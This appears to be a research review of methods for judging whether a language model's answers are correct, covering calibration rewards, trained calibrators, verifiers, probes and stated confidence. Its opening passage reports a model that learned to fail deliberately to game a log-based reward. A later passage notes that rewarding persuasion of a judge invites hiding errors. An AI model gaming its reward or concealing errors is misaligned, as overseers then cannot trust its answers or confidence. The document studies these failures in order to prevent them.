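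The squared error matters because a log-based penalty can reward deliberate failure. For an answer with a 25% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.25 minus an expected log penalty of 0.56, or −0.31. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. In a toy task of guessing the next draw from five unequal options, the model trained with the log penalty learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time and scored 0%, while the one trained with the squared error scored 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the log version did not learn to fail deliberately. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the standard version.

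RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy of ordinary training on HotpotQA and had the lowest calibration error. Its advantage over the classifiers was clearest on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58 and 0.60. On mathematics, the separate classifiers ranked answers better than plain RLCR did. RLCR matched them only after a warm-up in which the model was trained on 500 uncertainty analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up also lowered accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%, because the model often replaced an answer it had already found with a stray number. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

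The benefit varied with the starting model. RLCR also lowered calibration error with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.58 with each. Rewarding accuracy and calibration together also seems to have helped. When Damani and colleagues started from the model already trained for correctness and rewarded only its analysis and confidence, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the separate classifier.

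RLCR's confidences can also help choose answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven datasets.

### Whether the uncertainty analysis helps

To see what the written analysis contributed, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip it, and separately told the ordinary model to write one:

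| Model | HotpotQA: Brier score | HotpotQA: calibration error | New tasks: Brier score | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training, with analysis | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reward mattered much more than the analysis. Removing the analysis still hurt, but the RLCR model had always written one during training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) describes a similar test on a model that writes long reasoning traces. Cutting the model's assessment of its own confidence had only a minor effect, but calibration and ranking both got worse when the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked were removed.

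Damani and colleagues also tested whether a separate classifier can use the analysis. At sizes of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they trained one classifier on the ordinary model's responses and another on RLCR responses, which included the analysis but not the final confidence number. The two 7-billion-parameter classifiers performed about equally well. At the smaller sizes, the classifier trained on RLCR responses had better Brier scores and calibration.

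This fits the theoretical argument that an explanation is most useful to a reader that can follow it but couldn't have produced it. A simpler possibility is that a small classifier does well just by finding words that describe the model's confidence. For example, one question from the same dataset asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, but the paragraphs that give it were removed. The RLCR model answered "French", but wrote in its analysis that the passages gave no direct information and that its confidence was "relatively low". It then stated a confidence of 0.4, and deleting that number leaves the word "low" in place.

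The two classifiers also read responses from different models, so the responses differed in their reasoning and answers as well as in the analysis. A cleaner test would be to delete the analysis from the RLCR responses and retrain the classifier on the rest. Both classifiers would still read the model's reasoning, so even this test would compare two kinds of explanation rather than an explanation with none.

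### Pinocchio, a calibrator for many models

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one calibrator for many main models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, on 32,419 labelled responses to questions from 20 benchmarks. The responses came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Strong models make few mistakes on easy tests, so they favoured benchmarks on which such models get 20% to 80% of the answers right. They also put all responses to a question in either the training data or the test data, so that the calibrator would not be tested on questions whose difficulty it had memorized.

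Pinocchio reads the name of the benchmark, the name of the main model, the question and the response. It outputs one of two symbols, for right or wrong, and their relative probability is its confidence. On 1,953 held-out responses, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the main models' stated confidence and 0.649 for the best single-pass baseline, which combined stated confidence with response length.

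After recalibration, the stated confidence had a lower calibration error than Pinocchio (0.009 against 0.107) but a worse Brier score (0.231 against 0.164).

The lead over the baselines overstates how well Pinocchio reads responses. Accuracy on the 20 benchmarks ranged from 17% to 88%. Based on the published counts, ranking responses only by their benchmark's accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on this test set, well above the best baseline, which was not told the benchmark. Within single benchmarks, where knowing the benchmark doesn't help, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.79. It ranged from 0.96 on LiveBench to 0.56 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

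### What Pinocchio uses

Hayes and colleagues changed parts of the input and measured the effect on AUROC:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 |
| Without the main model's name | 0.850 |
| Without the names of the main model and the benchmark | 0.813 |
| Question left blank | 0.805 |
| Question replaced by a note that it was redacted | 0.795 |
| Response cut to 200 characters instead of 800 | 0.790 |
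| Response cut to 400 characters | 0.836 |
| Response cut to 1,600 characters | 0.869 |
| Hedging words removed | 0.864 |
| Hedging words added | 0.857 |

Hayes and colleagues blanked out the question and concluded that Pinocchio reads the answer and doesn't only judge how hard the question is. But they left in the benchmark's name, which is enough on its own to score about 0.75. The remaining response text also included both the explanation and the answer. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.805 comes from the explanation.

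Cutting the response short does not separate the explanation from the answer either. A cut to 200 characters removes only explanation if the response answers first, but if it explains first, the cut may remove the answer along with most of the explanation. Hayes and colleagues did not report separate results for these two kinds of response. In normal use Pinocchio receives at most 800 characters, about a long paragraph, so it may often evaluate a long solution without its ending.

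Removing words such as "maybe" and "I think" left the AUROC almost unchanged, so Pinocchio does not depend on explicit hedges. Adding hedges to every response lowered Pinocchio's average confidence by 0.056 but hardly changed the ranking. The ranking would probably hold even for a calibrator that is sensitive to hedges, since all the responses received them.

Hayes and colleagues ran a better test on 397 questions that some of the main models had answered correctly and others had not. They ranked the responses to each question separately, and Pinocchio's AUROC within questions averaged 0.726. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because the test compared only responses to the same question.

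The model's name could explain some of this result, since a calibrator could rank strong models above weak ones. The researchers therefore swapped responses between models while leaving the name in the prompt unchanged. Pinocchio's confidence still predicted whether the swapped-in response was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705. However, a calibrator could still use writing style to recognize a weaker model's response. A calibrator able to solve the question could also do well on this test by seeing only the answers.

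Pinocchio does not seem to work by finding the faulty step. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge single steps of a chain of thought, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since it was not trained on step labels, but it does distinguish Pinocchio from a step verifier. Its size also made little difference. A version with 0.8 billion parameters, tested on text only, reached an AUROC of 0.861. If much of the performance came from solving the questions or checking difficult reasoning, a model ten times larger should have done noticeably better.

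The calibrator was still useful. With a threshold set so that 90% of accepted responses were right, it accepted between 27% and 35% of responses, depending on the main model. It could also correct predictions when three models each gave a response. Choosing the response with the highest confidence was right 67.4% of the time, 5.4 points more than always using the best of the three models. Learning which model does best on each benchmark might achieve part of this gain without reading the responses. Hayes and colleagues did not report results for that method or for a majority vote.

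### Readers with and without the explanation

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing control. The researchers trained three versions of a reader based on Qwen3-8B. One saw only the question, one also saw the letter of the chosen answer, and one saw the full response. All three predicted whether Llama3.1-8B had correctly answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. The researchers trained one set of readers on about 10,000 responses from Llama3.1-8B alone, and another on responses from eight models.

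| Reader's input | Trained on one model: accuracy | AUROC | Trained on eight models: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |

(Accuracy here is the share of answers that the reader correctly judged right or wrong.)

Given only the question, the reader trained on one model reached an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the answer letter raised the AUROC by 0.075. Adding the rest of the response raised it by another 0.047 and increased accuracy by 4.7 points. That accuracy gain is well beyond sampling noise, because the test set had about 3,500 questions and the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points. Comparing the reader of the whole response only with guessing would have made the explanation's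 contribution look several times larger than it was.

The gain was a little smaller for the reader trained on eight models, at 0.038. That reader had more examples for learning which questions are hard and which answers are plausible, so the explanation added less. In Ye and Durrett's experiments with attribution scores, the explanation also added less once the control had useful facts about the input.

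Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than a plain "4". But the full responses averaged 198 tokens (words or parts of words), and those to mathematics questions often included over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The gain could come from hedges, style, visible mistakes or intermediate results that helped the reader solve the question. Pinocchio's results suggest that explicit hedges contribute little, but the two studies used different models and questions. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the content matters by giving the reader an explanation from another question with the same answer letter.

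Their study also suggests that a calibrator loses little by not being the model that wrote the response. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. When the models could also see the response, Qwen2.5-72B predicted both models' correctness better than Llama3-70B did, probably because it knew more of the answers. These results count against one reason Damani and colleagues suggest for RLCR's success on new tasks, that a model judging itself can use the same internal representations it used to solve the problem.

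### Verifiers with parts of the solution removed

Choosing among several solutions to one problem is another way to hold difficulty fixed. Xu, Dong and colleagues did this with verifiers that others had already trained, and removed parts of what the verifiers read. In one set of tests, Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent, averaged over four mathematics datasets:

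| Verifier's input | Outcome verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and whole solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Whole solution without the problem | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Problem and second half of the steps | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Problem and first half of the steps | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Whole solution with the wrong problem | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Given only the first half of the steps, which usually stops before the final answer, the outcome verifier kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points of improvement, and the step verifier kept 4.9 of 8.2. Some short solutions may have reached their result by the halfway point, but it is unlikely that most of them had. This is good evidence that a trained verifier can find signs of a coming error in the reasoning itself, without seeing the answer or relying on the question's difficulty.

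The other rows show that both verifiers still chose much better than chance without the problem, so they must have relied largely on whether a solution was internally consistent. With the wrong problem, they did slightly worse than no verifier. Changing the numbers in a problem affected another verifier's scores more than replacing the whole problem did, especially on GSM8K. So the verifiers do compare the solution with the problem when they have one. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that verifiers judge consistency more than they understand the problem. A solution based on a misreading of the problem could therefore score highly if its reasoning is consistent, especially if its numbers match the problem's.

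They also gave a verifier only the final answer, which changed its scores more than any other cut. This does not show that a bare answer is useless, because the verifier was trained on whole solutions and its scores may be erratic for an input unlike any it had seen. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each kind of input.

Using a verifier to choose among solutions helped much less when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 64.4% right without a verifier and 66.5% when a small step verifier chose among 16 solutions. With the problem removed from the verifier's input, the figure was 66.1%. It is hard to tell from differences this small which part of the input mattered.

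### New tasks and new models

Damani and colleagues' classifiers did poorly at both ranking and calibration on tasks they had not been trained on. Two of them, which differed only in training loss, were badly calibrated on different datasets. The classifier trained with log loss had a calibration error of 0.64 on SimpleQA, where the main model got 12% of the answers right, and 0.07 on GSM8K, where it got 80% right. For the classifier trained on the Brier score, the errors were 0.06 and 0.63. The log-loss classifier gave high confidence on both datasets and the Brier classifier gave low confidence on both, so each looked well calibrated only where its confidence happened to match the main model's accuracy.

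Calibrators trained on more varied responses generalized better. Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models it had never seen, and it was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the calibrator was trained. A version trained only on responses from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding responses from three weaker models raised this to 0.814. In another test, Hayes and colleagues trained with five benchmarks left out at a time. The AUROC was 0.875 on the benchmarks left out and 0.877 on the others.

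Comparing these figures with Damani and colleagues' 0.58 overstates Pinocchio's advantage, though the advantage is probably real. Hayes and colleagues pooled responses from several benchmarks, so part of their AUROC comes from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. Damani and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset and then averaged the results.

On new models or datasets, the probabilities were often inaccurate even when the ranking was still good. On four of the unseen models, Pinocchio's calibration error was 0.259. Fitting a simple rescaling rule to 100 labelled responses reduced it to 0.076 or less. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem when they moved their eight-model reader from MMLU to TRIVIAQA. It ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers as well as a reader trained on TRIVIAQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating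 it on 5% of the new dataset reduced the error to 0.031. A user with a new model or task may therefore need about a hundred labelled answers before trusting the probabilities, even if the ranking is already good.

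## Signals that need no reading of the explanation

A trained reader of explanations needs many labelled responses and a second language model that runs on every answer. Cheaper signals also predict whether an answer is right, so reading the explanation is worth the cost only if it adds to them. The main ones are these:

| Signal | What it requires from the main model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
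| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated words | Almost none |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | A full response per sample |
| Length | The reasoning trace, or a count of its tokens | None |
| Course of uncertainty | Probabilities at every step, sometimes the weights | From almost none to a further pass per token |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | Very little |
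| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words or a written analysis |

Many users have access to only some of these signals. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper on uncertainty in reasoning models, notes that paid interfaces to proprietary reasoning models don't provide probabilities for the reasoning. Users of these interfaces can still use agreement, stated confidence and, if the interface reports it, length.

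### Token probabilities

The usual score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes" or "true" when asked whether its own answer is right. For a whole trace, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses only the least probable 10% of tokens, because most of the others are generic. Averaging over all the tokens gave almost the same rankings there (a correlation of 0.98).

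Damani and colleagues noted that a model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which can make the answer's probability uninformative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied this with Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals to predict whether an answer was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was 0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with reasoning on.

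Althoubi concludes that a higher probability predicts an error when the model reasons, but the weights support this only once the other five signals are taken into account. Considered alone, the probability could still be higher for right answers.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A user can measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. If a model gives a journalist's birth year as "1885" six times, "in 1885" twice and "1886" twice, exact matching gives a confidence of 0.6 and matching by meaning gives 0.8.

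Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then measures how evenly the samples are spread across the groups. For the 80/20 split here, it is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. It would be zero if all the samples fell in one group. Entropy is not a probability, so it must be rescaled against labelled answers before it can be used as a confidence score.

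Althoubi compared twelve signals on eight open models, sampling eight answers to each problem in five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Agreement among the answers was the strongest single signal, and the entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model.

Agreement between a model's answers is misleading when the model repeats the same mistake, and reasoning makes this more common. Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If three of four wrong samples give 12 and the fourth gives 15, that chance is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it, and it rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five datasets. The increase persisted on problems that the model got wrong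 at least twice both with and without reasoning. This check was needed because reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could have left only the hardest problems in the comparison.

According to Althoubi, an earlier study by Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples and 0.46 at detecting errors on which all fifteen samples agreed. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, because errors on which all samples agree have the lowest possible entropy, so no correct answer can have lower entropy. Reading the explanation can add the most for these errors, since agreement between samples gives no sign of a mistake.

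Lucky guesses also limit agreement on multiple-choice questions. Let a be the model's accuracy and g the chance of guessing right, and suppose the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. It then knows the answer to a share K = (a − g)/(1 − g) of the questions. At best, known answers rank above all wrong ones and lucky guesses tie with them, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a

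Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on a difficult four-option science test. By this formula, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses and the AUROC ceiling was 0.735, so its AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it looks. A calibrator that knows the subject could exceed the ceiling, because it could tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

### The length of the reasoning

Longer reasoning traces are more often wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the two distributions overlapped substantially. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) proposed using length by itself as a confidence score. Althoubi reports their AUROCs as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models.

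Devic and colleagues attributed the difference to reasoning training, but Althoubi's results suggest that the type of question explains it. On open-ended mathematics, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, and on MATH-500 it was as high for models answering without reasoning as for reasoning models. On multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Hard mathematics problems take more steps and models get them wrong more often, so length probably partly measures difficulty. A calibrator given only the question can also estimate difficulty. Length also transferred poorly, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other datasets than on MATH-500 in all eight models.

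Length can account for signals that seem to depend on the trace's content. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but the AUROC fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports a smaller loss of signal. With length and question held fixed, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per thousand characters than correct ones on one task, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.69. On another task the estimate was 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.82 to 2.45. A calibrator that reads the trace should therefore be compared with one that uses only its length.

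### The course of uncertainty across a trace

An average over a trace hides where the model was uncertain. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, kept some of this information. At each token they computed three measures:

- the entropy of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token chosen, which is greatest when p is 0.5
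- the squared length of the gradient of p, which estimates how much p would change if the model's parameters were slightly different

They computed all three for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gave six series per trace. They reduced each series to five numbers: its averages near the start, middle and end, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. A logistic regression then predicted correctness from the 30 numbers.

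The table gives its AUROC on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. Self-Certainty, the competing method, measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution.

| Model | GSM8K: profile | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: profile | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
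| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The profile did well on arithmetic, but for two of the five models it was close to guessing on the logic puzzles. The comparison with Self-Certainty also favours the profile, because the regression learned from labelled answers and Self-Certainty uses none. Most of the result can be obtained without the compute-heavy gradients, since single measures based on probabilities alone reached AUROCs of up to 0.78.

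Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. If the slope is measured per token, trace length could again explain part of the difference, because the same total fall is steeper in a shorter trace.

Grünefeld and colleagues still reached 0.80 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. A system could use such an early score to abandon a bad attempt. However, 300 tokens may cover most of a short arithmetic solution, so the result is weaker evidence about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

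### Probes on internal activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes (small classifiers of a model's activations) to predict whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct. The probes' scores were well calibrated, and stopping the model when the probe classified an answer as correct reduced token use by 24% without loss of accuracy.

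Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested whether text adds anything to activations. Their probe takes the activations at the end of each reasoning step and ranks several solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot help it. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, where accuracy is the share of problems on which the top-ranked of eight solutions was right:

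| Input | AUROC within problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Both | 0.707 | 86.2% |

Adding the text did not help, but this was a poor test of whether text can help, because the text reader had only 2.6 million parameters and no pretraining. It had to learn language and arithmetic from the labelled solutions. Pretrained readers do much better. A 7-billion-parameter step verifier did about as well as the probe on GSM8K and better on harder mathematics, but it used roughly 100,000 times as much computation per solution.

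When Qwen3 wrote a reasoning trace first, the probe worked better using only activations from the final answer section. On MATH-500, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.88 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Li and Zhu suggest that activations during the trace reflect mistakes the model goes on to correct. The model computes the answer section's activations from everything it has already written, including the trace, so they can still summarise the reasoning in a form that a small classifier can use.

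### Confidence stated before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. One prompt described in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) has the model solve the problem, review its reasoning and pick one of ten confidence classes, the lowest being "Almost no chance". Comparing the confidence stated before and after the reasoning shows what the reasoning adds to the model's own assessment.

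Finlay and colleagues at Cohere trained models to make both statements. The target was P(correct | question) for the first and P(correct | question, reasoning, answer) for the second.

During training, the model attempted each problem 32 times. The reward for its first estimate was 1 minus the squared distance between the estimate and the share of attempts that succeeded. The reward for its second estimate used the same formula, but replaced that share with 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. A further reward for correct answers kept the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

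For one problem in which two rounds of infection lead to 196 cases of flu, the 7-billion-parameter model started with a confidence of 0.80. It set up the wrong equation, got a solution that wasn't the whole number the question required, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

On a set of mathematics problems, the second estimate had a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.022 and 0.80 for a 30-billion one. Finlay and colleagues report only averages for the first estimate. The table shows how much higher each estimate was, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones:

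| Questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

For a perfectly calibrated estimate, this gap equals the fraction by which it lowers the Brier score of a constant guess. The 7-billion-parameter model was close to calibrated on mathematics, so its estimate removed roughly 16% of the constant's Brier score before reasoning and 29% after. (The reported score after reasoning, 0.130, is actually 24% below the constant's 0.172.)

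The larger model's improvement overstates the value of reasoning, because its first estimate was badly trained. That estimate averaged about 0.88 on SimpleQA, though the model got only 5% of the questions right. Finlay and colleagues had found that the other rewards tend to outweigh the reward for the first estimate, so they began by training the first estimate alone, for 400 steps with the smaller model but only 100 with the larger.

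The second estimate comes after both the reasoning and the answer, and an answer such as 14 may by itself lower the model's confidence. An estimate made after the answer but without the reasoning would separate their effects.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It fixed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to factual questions and asked the model how uncertain it was, with or without first reasoning about its uncertainty. Reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.66 and lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.34. Because the answers were fixed, the gain came from what the model wrote about them. Training the model to predict how much its own samples would disagree raised the AUROC to 0.82 and cut the calibration error to 0.07. The trained model needed only one pass instead of repeated samples.

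*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's. Accuracy hardly changed, but the reward reduced calibration error on factual questions from 0.38 to 0.05, and the share of wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence from 89% to 4%.

### Whether the explanation supports the confidence

In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model is confident only when its explanation supports the answer. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence, C, from the probability of its chosen option after it wrote the explanation. A second language model, which was not given the right answer, scored how well the explanation supported that option. This score, Q, ran from 0 to 1 and used criteria such as evidence and coherence. The alignment error is the average of |C − Q|. They then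 trained three models, rewarding right answers, supported answers and confidence that did not exceed the support.

The alignment error fell for all three models on mathematics and medical questions. On mathematics the calibration error fell too. On the medical questions, Gemma 2 9B shows why the two can come apart:

| Gemma 2 9B, medical questions | Accuracy | Support | Alignment error | Calibration error |
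|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.8% | 81.5% | 18.3% | 46.9% |
| Trained for correctness only | 54.6% | 82.6% | 16.9% | 43.3% |
| Trained with CoRA | 55.6% | 94.5% | 6.0% | 42.2% |

The model's average confidence barely changed, staying at about 98%. The alignment error fell because the explanations looked better supported, but 44% of the answers were still wrong. The average support score was 5.5 points below 100%. Even if that whole shortfall came from wrong answers, their explanations would still average 88%. These scores came from a different judge than the one used in training, so they weren't the result of one judge's quirks. A calibrator that relied on such a judge's ratings would miss most of this model's errors.

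Xiong and colleagues also predicted correctness from surface features of the explanations' language. Before training, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.82 on mathematics but only 0.50 to 0.61 on the medical and science questions. CoRA raised the mathematics AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.67 to 0.74, so training can make an explanation's wording more informative about errors. The gains were smaller for the other two models.

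### More confident without being more accurate

Writing an explanation means arguing for an answer, which may raise the model's confidence whether or not the answer is right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, prompted the LLaMA models to explain before answering and found many confident wrong answers. With one worked example in the prompt instead of none, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 36% to 59%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.05 to 0.23. These figures don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because adding the worked example changed other things too.

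Althoubi cites two later studies of the question. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that chain of thought raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

Damani and colleagues' model, trained for correct answers alone, claimed near-certainty almost every time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, and Finlay and colleagues found much the same in other models:

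| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 52% → 62% | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 63% → 74% | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Cohere 7B, mathematics | 76% → 79% | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics | 75% → 83% | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

After training, the calibration error in each row nearly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the models were nearly certain of every answer. The models became more accurate, but their confidence no longer helped tell right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because the training reward gives no credit for expressing doubt.

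### Combining signals

Althoubi gained little by combining easily computed signals. A fitted combination of agreement, length, hedging, token entropy, log-probability and a probe improved AUROC by 0.012 over agreement alone when the data used for fitting were included. On the four datasets not used for fitting, the average change was −0.0003.

Better ranking may not change any decisions. Althoubi weighted the votes of eight samples by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. None significantly beat a plain majority vote, because the weighted vote chose a different answer only 1.5% of the time. None of the six confidence signals came from a trained reader of the explanation, so the result doesn't show whether reading the explanation adds anything to agreement among samples.

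Xu, Wang and colleagues compared such a reader with other signals on the same answers. They fine-tuned a model with the same architecture as the main one, Qwen3-8B, to predict correctness from the question and the full response. These are the AUROCs for main models trained on HotpotQA and on mathematics:

| Signal | HotpotQA | New tasks | Mathematics | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
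| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Answer probability | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Trained reader | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The reader did best in every comparison, including on new tasks, where the classifiers of Damani and colleagues had done poorly. Overtraining explains part of the difference. When Xu, Wang and colleagues kept training the reader, its Brier score on new tasks worsened from 0.18 to 0.26. They interpret its success as evidence that hidden features hold more information than words. But the reader receives the response as text and computes its own hidden features from it, so the result is better evidence for trained readers than for probes on the main model. The result also doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because no version of the reader was given only the question and answer.

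They then trained the main model to write responses that the reader could judge accurately. The added reward was the negative squared difference between the reader's score and the outcome, so it was higher when the reader gave wrong answers low scores. Rewarding the model for convincing a judge would instead give it a reason to hide errors. After both models were updated, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and from 0.86 to 0.88 on mathematics. Accuracy rose by about a point on HotpotQA and was almost unchanged on mathematics.

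## Whether explanations are sound and whether they report the model's reasoning

A calibrator can predict a model's errors without anyone knowing which features of the explanation it relies on. It might succeed because sound reasoning tends to lead to right answers, or because the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. Soundness and faithfulness need separate tests. Researchers test soundness by checking the explanation's steps, and faithfulness by changing the question or the written reasoning and recording how the model responds.

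### Valid traces and right answers

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on synthetic word problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, then asks how many organs a marsh contains. Arithmetic starts again at 0 after 22, so every quantity is between 0 and 22. A program checks the model's trace against a list of the quantities each step should use.

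The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows results on 4,096 test problems at each of three levels. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts. The AUROC is for a confidence score with two values, high for a valid trace and low for an invalid one.

| Operations needed | Accuracy | Share of right answers with an invalid trace | Right if trace valid | Right if trace invalid | AUROC |
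|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96% | 32% | 0.87 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 94% | 32% | 0.81 |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the right answers (750 of 2,376) had invalid traces, so a right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was valid. Validity was still a strong cue for a calibrator, which uses the trace to judge whether the answer is right. Only 109 of the 1,720 wrong answers had valid traces, so most of the cue's errors were right answers with invalid traces.

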